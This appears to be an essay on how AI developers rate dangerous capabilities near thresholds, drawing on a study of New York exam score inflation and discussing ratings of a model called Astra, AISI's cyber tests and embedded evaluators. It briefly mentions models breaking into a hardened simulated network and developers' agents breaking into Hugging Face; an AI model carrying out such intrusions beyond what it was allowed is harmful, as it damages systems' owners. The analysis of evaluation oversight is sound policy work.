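Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied about 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took between 2003–04 and 2009–10. They used the same kind of estimator as the French and British studies, with the advantage that the grading rules showed in advance where to look. Schools had to re-score maths and science papers that first got between 60 and 64, so those were the scores graders were most likely to raise.

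Researchers estimated that graders had inflated about 44 per cent of the scores that would have fallen just below a pass mark, or about 6 per cent of all exams. *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016) reports that a student was 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64 on the history exam.

The pattern of scores suggests that re-scoring did more than correct honest mistakes. In maths and science, nearly all the extra papers scored exactly 55 or 65, the pass marks, whereas honest corrections would have scattered scores above and below them. Scores on the city's tests for younger children, which the state graded centrally, showed no bunching.

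The graders don't seem to have done it for money or to protect their schools. The practice was at least as common before the federal and city governments began holding schools to account for results. In an experiment that paid staff at some schools for better results, those schools inflated 41 per cent of near misses and the others inflated 44 per cent. Dee and colleagues think that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of barely failing. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but it lowered the chance of completing the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10, apparently because students missed the extra study that failing would have led to.

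After the Wall Street Journal exposed the pattern in February 2011, the state banned re-scoring in May and then ordered that teachers stop grading their own students' exams. New York City tried central grading at some schools in 2012 and extended it to all of them in 2013.

| June exams | Near misses inflated, schools that joined the 2012 trial | Near misses inflated, other schools |
|---|---|---|
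| 2010, before the reforms | 73 per cent | 62 per cent |
| 2011, no re-scoring | 17 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 2012, central grading in trial schools only | 0.4 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 2013, central grading everywhere | None detected | None detected |

These figures cover only the pass mark of 65, which by 2010 was the one that mattered for nearly all students. The 0.4 per cent is too small to distinguish from zero. The trial schools weren't chosen for being unusually honest, so the 2012 comparison is good evidence that moving the grading out of the school removed the remaining inflation. The comparison doesn't show what effect central grading would have had if re-scoring had still been allowed.

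The re-scoring rule would have favoured students even if every grader had been scrupulous, because it gave a second chance only to those who had failed. A developer could make the same mistake in reverse by re-checking only the results that put its model over a threshold. Suppose a model's ability is exactly at the threshold, so that each independent test has an even chance of putting it over.

| Tests allowed | Chance of a rating over the line if one result below it settles the matter | Chance if one result over it settles the matter |
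|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 2 | 25 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 3 | 12.5 per cent | 87.5 per cent |

With three tests, even if nobody cheats, the same model is seven times as likely to end up over the threshold under the second rule as under the first.

### Borderline calls

OpenAI's most important recent decisions look more like the second rule. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of tests, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It immediately applied the stricter controls described in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical.

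Even then, the company could have defended the lower rating of High. The first condition requires successful attacks on "many" well-protected systems, and the company's experts had tried two. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for Astra, but neither model solved any in the top category.

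OpenAI gave Astra a High rating in biology as a precaution. The model exceeded the threshold on three of four tests, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI said laboratory studies might eventually change its conclusion. Anthropic made a similar choice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them.

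These cases count against the prediction that developers will underrate their models' capabilities. The biology rating probably made little difference to OpenAI, which already had High safeguards in place. The cybersecurity rating is better evidence because it delayed OpenAI by weeks. But OpenAI gave that rating just after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when underrating a model's hacking ability would have been especially embarrassing. Customers also learn from a Critical rating that the model is very powerful.

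Precautionary ratings are also the ones that companies announce, but any bunching would be among the models they rate just below a level. Astra has two such ratings. It scored below the Critical threshold on all four current biology tests. Its closest result was on predicting how well altered viruses assemble, where it got 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as its predecessor's score. OpenAI set some of these thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary. Astra also scored far below the thresholds on two older tests that OpenAI had just replaced, so the change gives little reason for suspicion.

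The rating for self-improvement is more debatable. OpenAI rated Astra below High, although the model solved 78 per cent of 41 real bugs from the company's own research, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI points out that the model still fails on some of the difficult bugs, and that its success at training a small model doesn't show it could run a very large training project. Both points are reasonable, but a company that wanted to stay below the threshold would make similar ones, and an outsider can't tell from the scores alone whether OpenAI had that motive.

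### Bringing in outside graders

On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test that supports OpenAI's Critical rating. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the successor completed 12 runs. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right way to measure what they can do. However, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

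This confirmation is valuable because it comes from a body that doesn't sell the model. But it came three months after the release, and it checked a rating that was already strict. In New York, the exam papers with inflated marks were the ones that had just passed, so re-marking only the failures would never have exposed them. The equivalent for AI is to re-test models that developers have rated just below a capability threshold.

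Outsiders also tested Astra before its release, under tighter limits. AISI examined how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning, but it had little time and couldn't finish testing the model as an agent. SecureBio and Irregular supplied results, and OpenAI decided what those results meant for the rating.

Two new arrangements give outsiders more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access much like employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four groups that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential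 information and ask for delays.

Embedded evaluators can see things that don't show up in the final scores, such as how many times a team ran a test or whether it dropped one after a bad result. That could expose one-sided re-checking. But the company still assigns the rating, whereas in New York central graders took over grading from the schools. Bank examiners are also backed by a regulator that can act on what they find, while METR can publish a disagreement but can't make Anthropic change its rating.

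People who work alongside a company's staff for years may also become reluctant to embarrass them, much as teachers were reluctant to fail students they knew. Dee and colleagues found that a department's rate of inflation persisted when the same teachers stayed, but the old rate barely predicted the new one when all of them had left. Replacing embedded evaluators every year or two might therefore help, though each new group would need time to learn how the company works.

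Tests that leave less to judgement would also help, up to a point. Graders adjusted scores less on multiple-choice exams than on essays, but even a chemistry exam with no written answers showed some bunching. And the most informative tests of a dangerous ability are often open-ended, like setting Astra to work on a real browser for 29 hours. Lifland and colleagues would ideally have outside assessors judge each company's overall risk and let the government set a maximum. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective, which would leave the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

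The ban on re-scoring cut score inflation by about four-fifths, even though teachers still graded their own schools' papers. A developer could adopt a similar rule now by publishing its tests, thresholds, treatment of refusals and number of attempts before it tests a new model. Outside evaluators could then concentrate on re-testing results close to a threshold, and Astra's rating for self-improvement would be a good one to re-test first.
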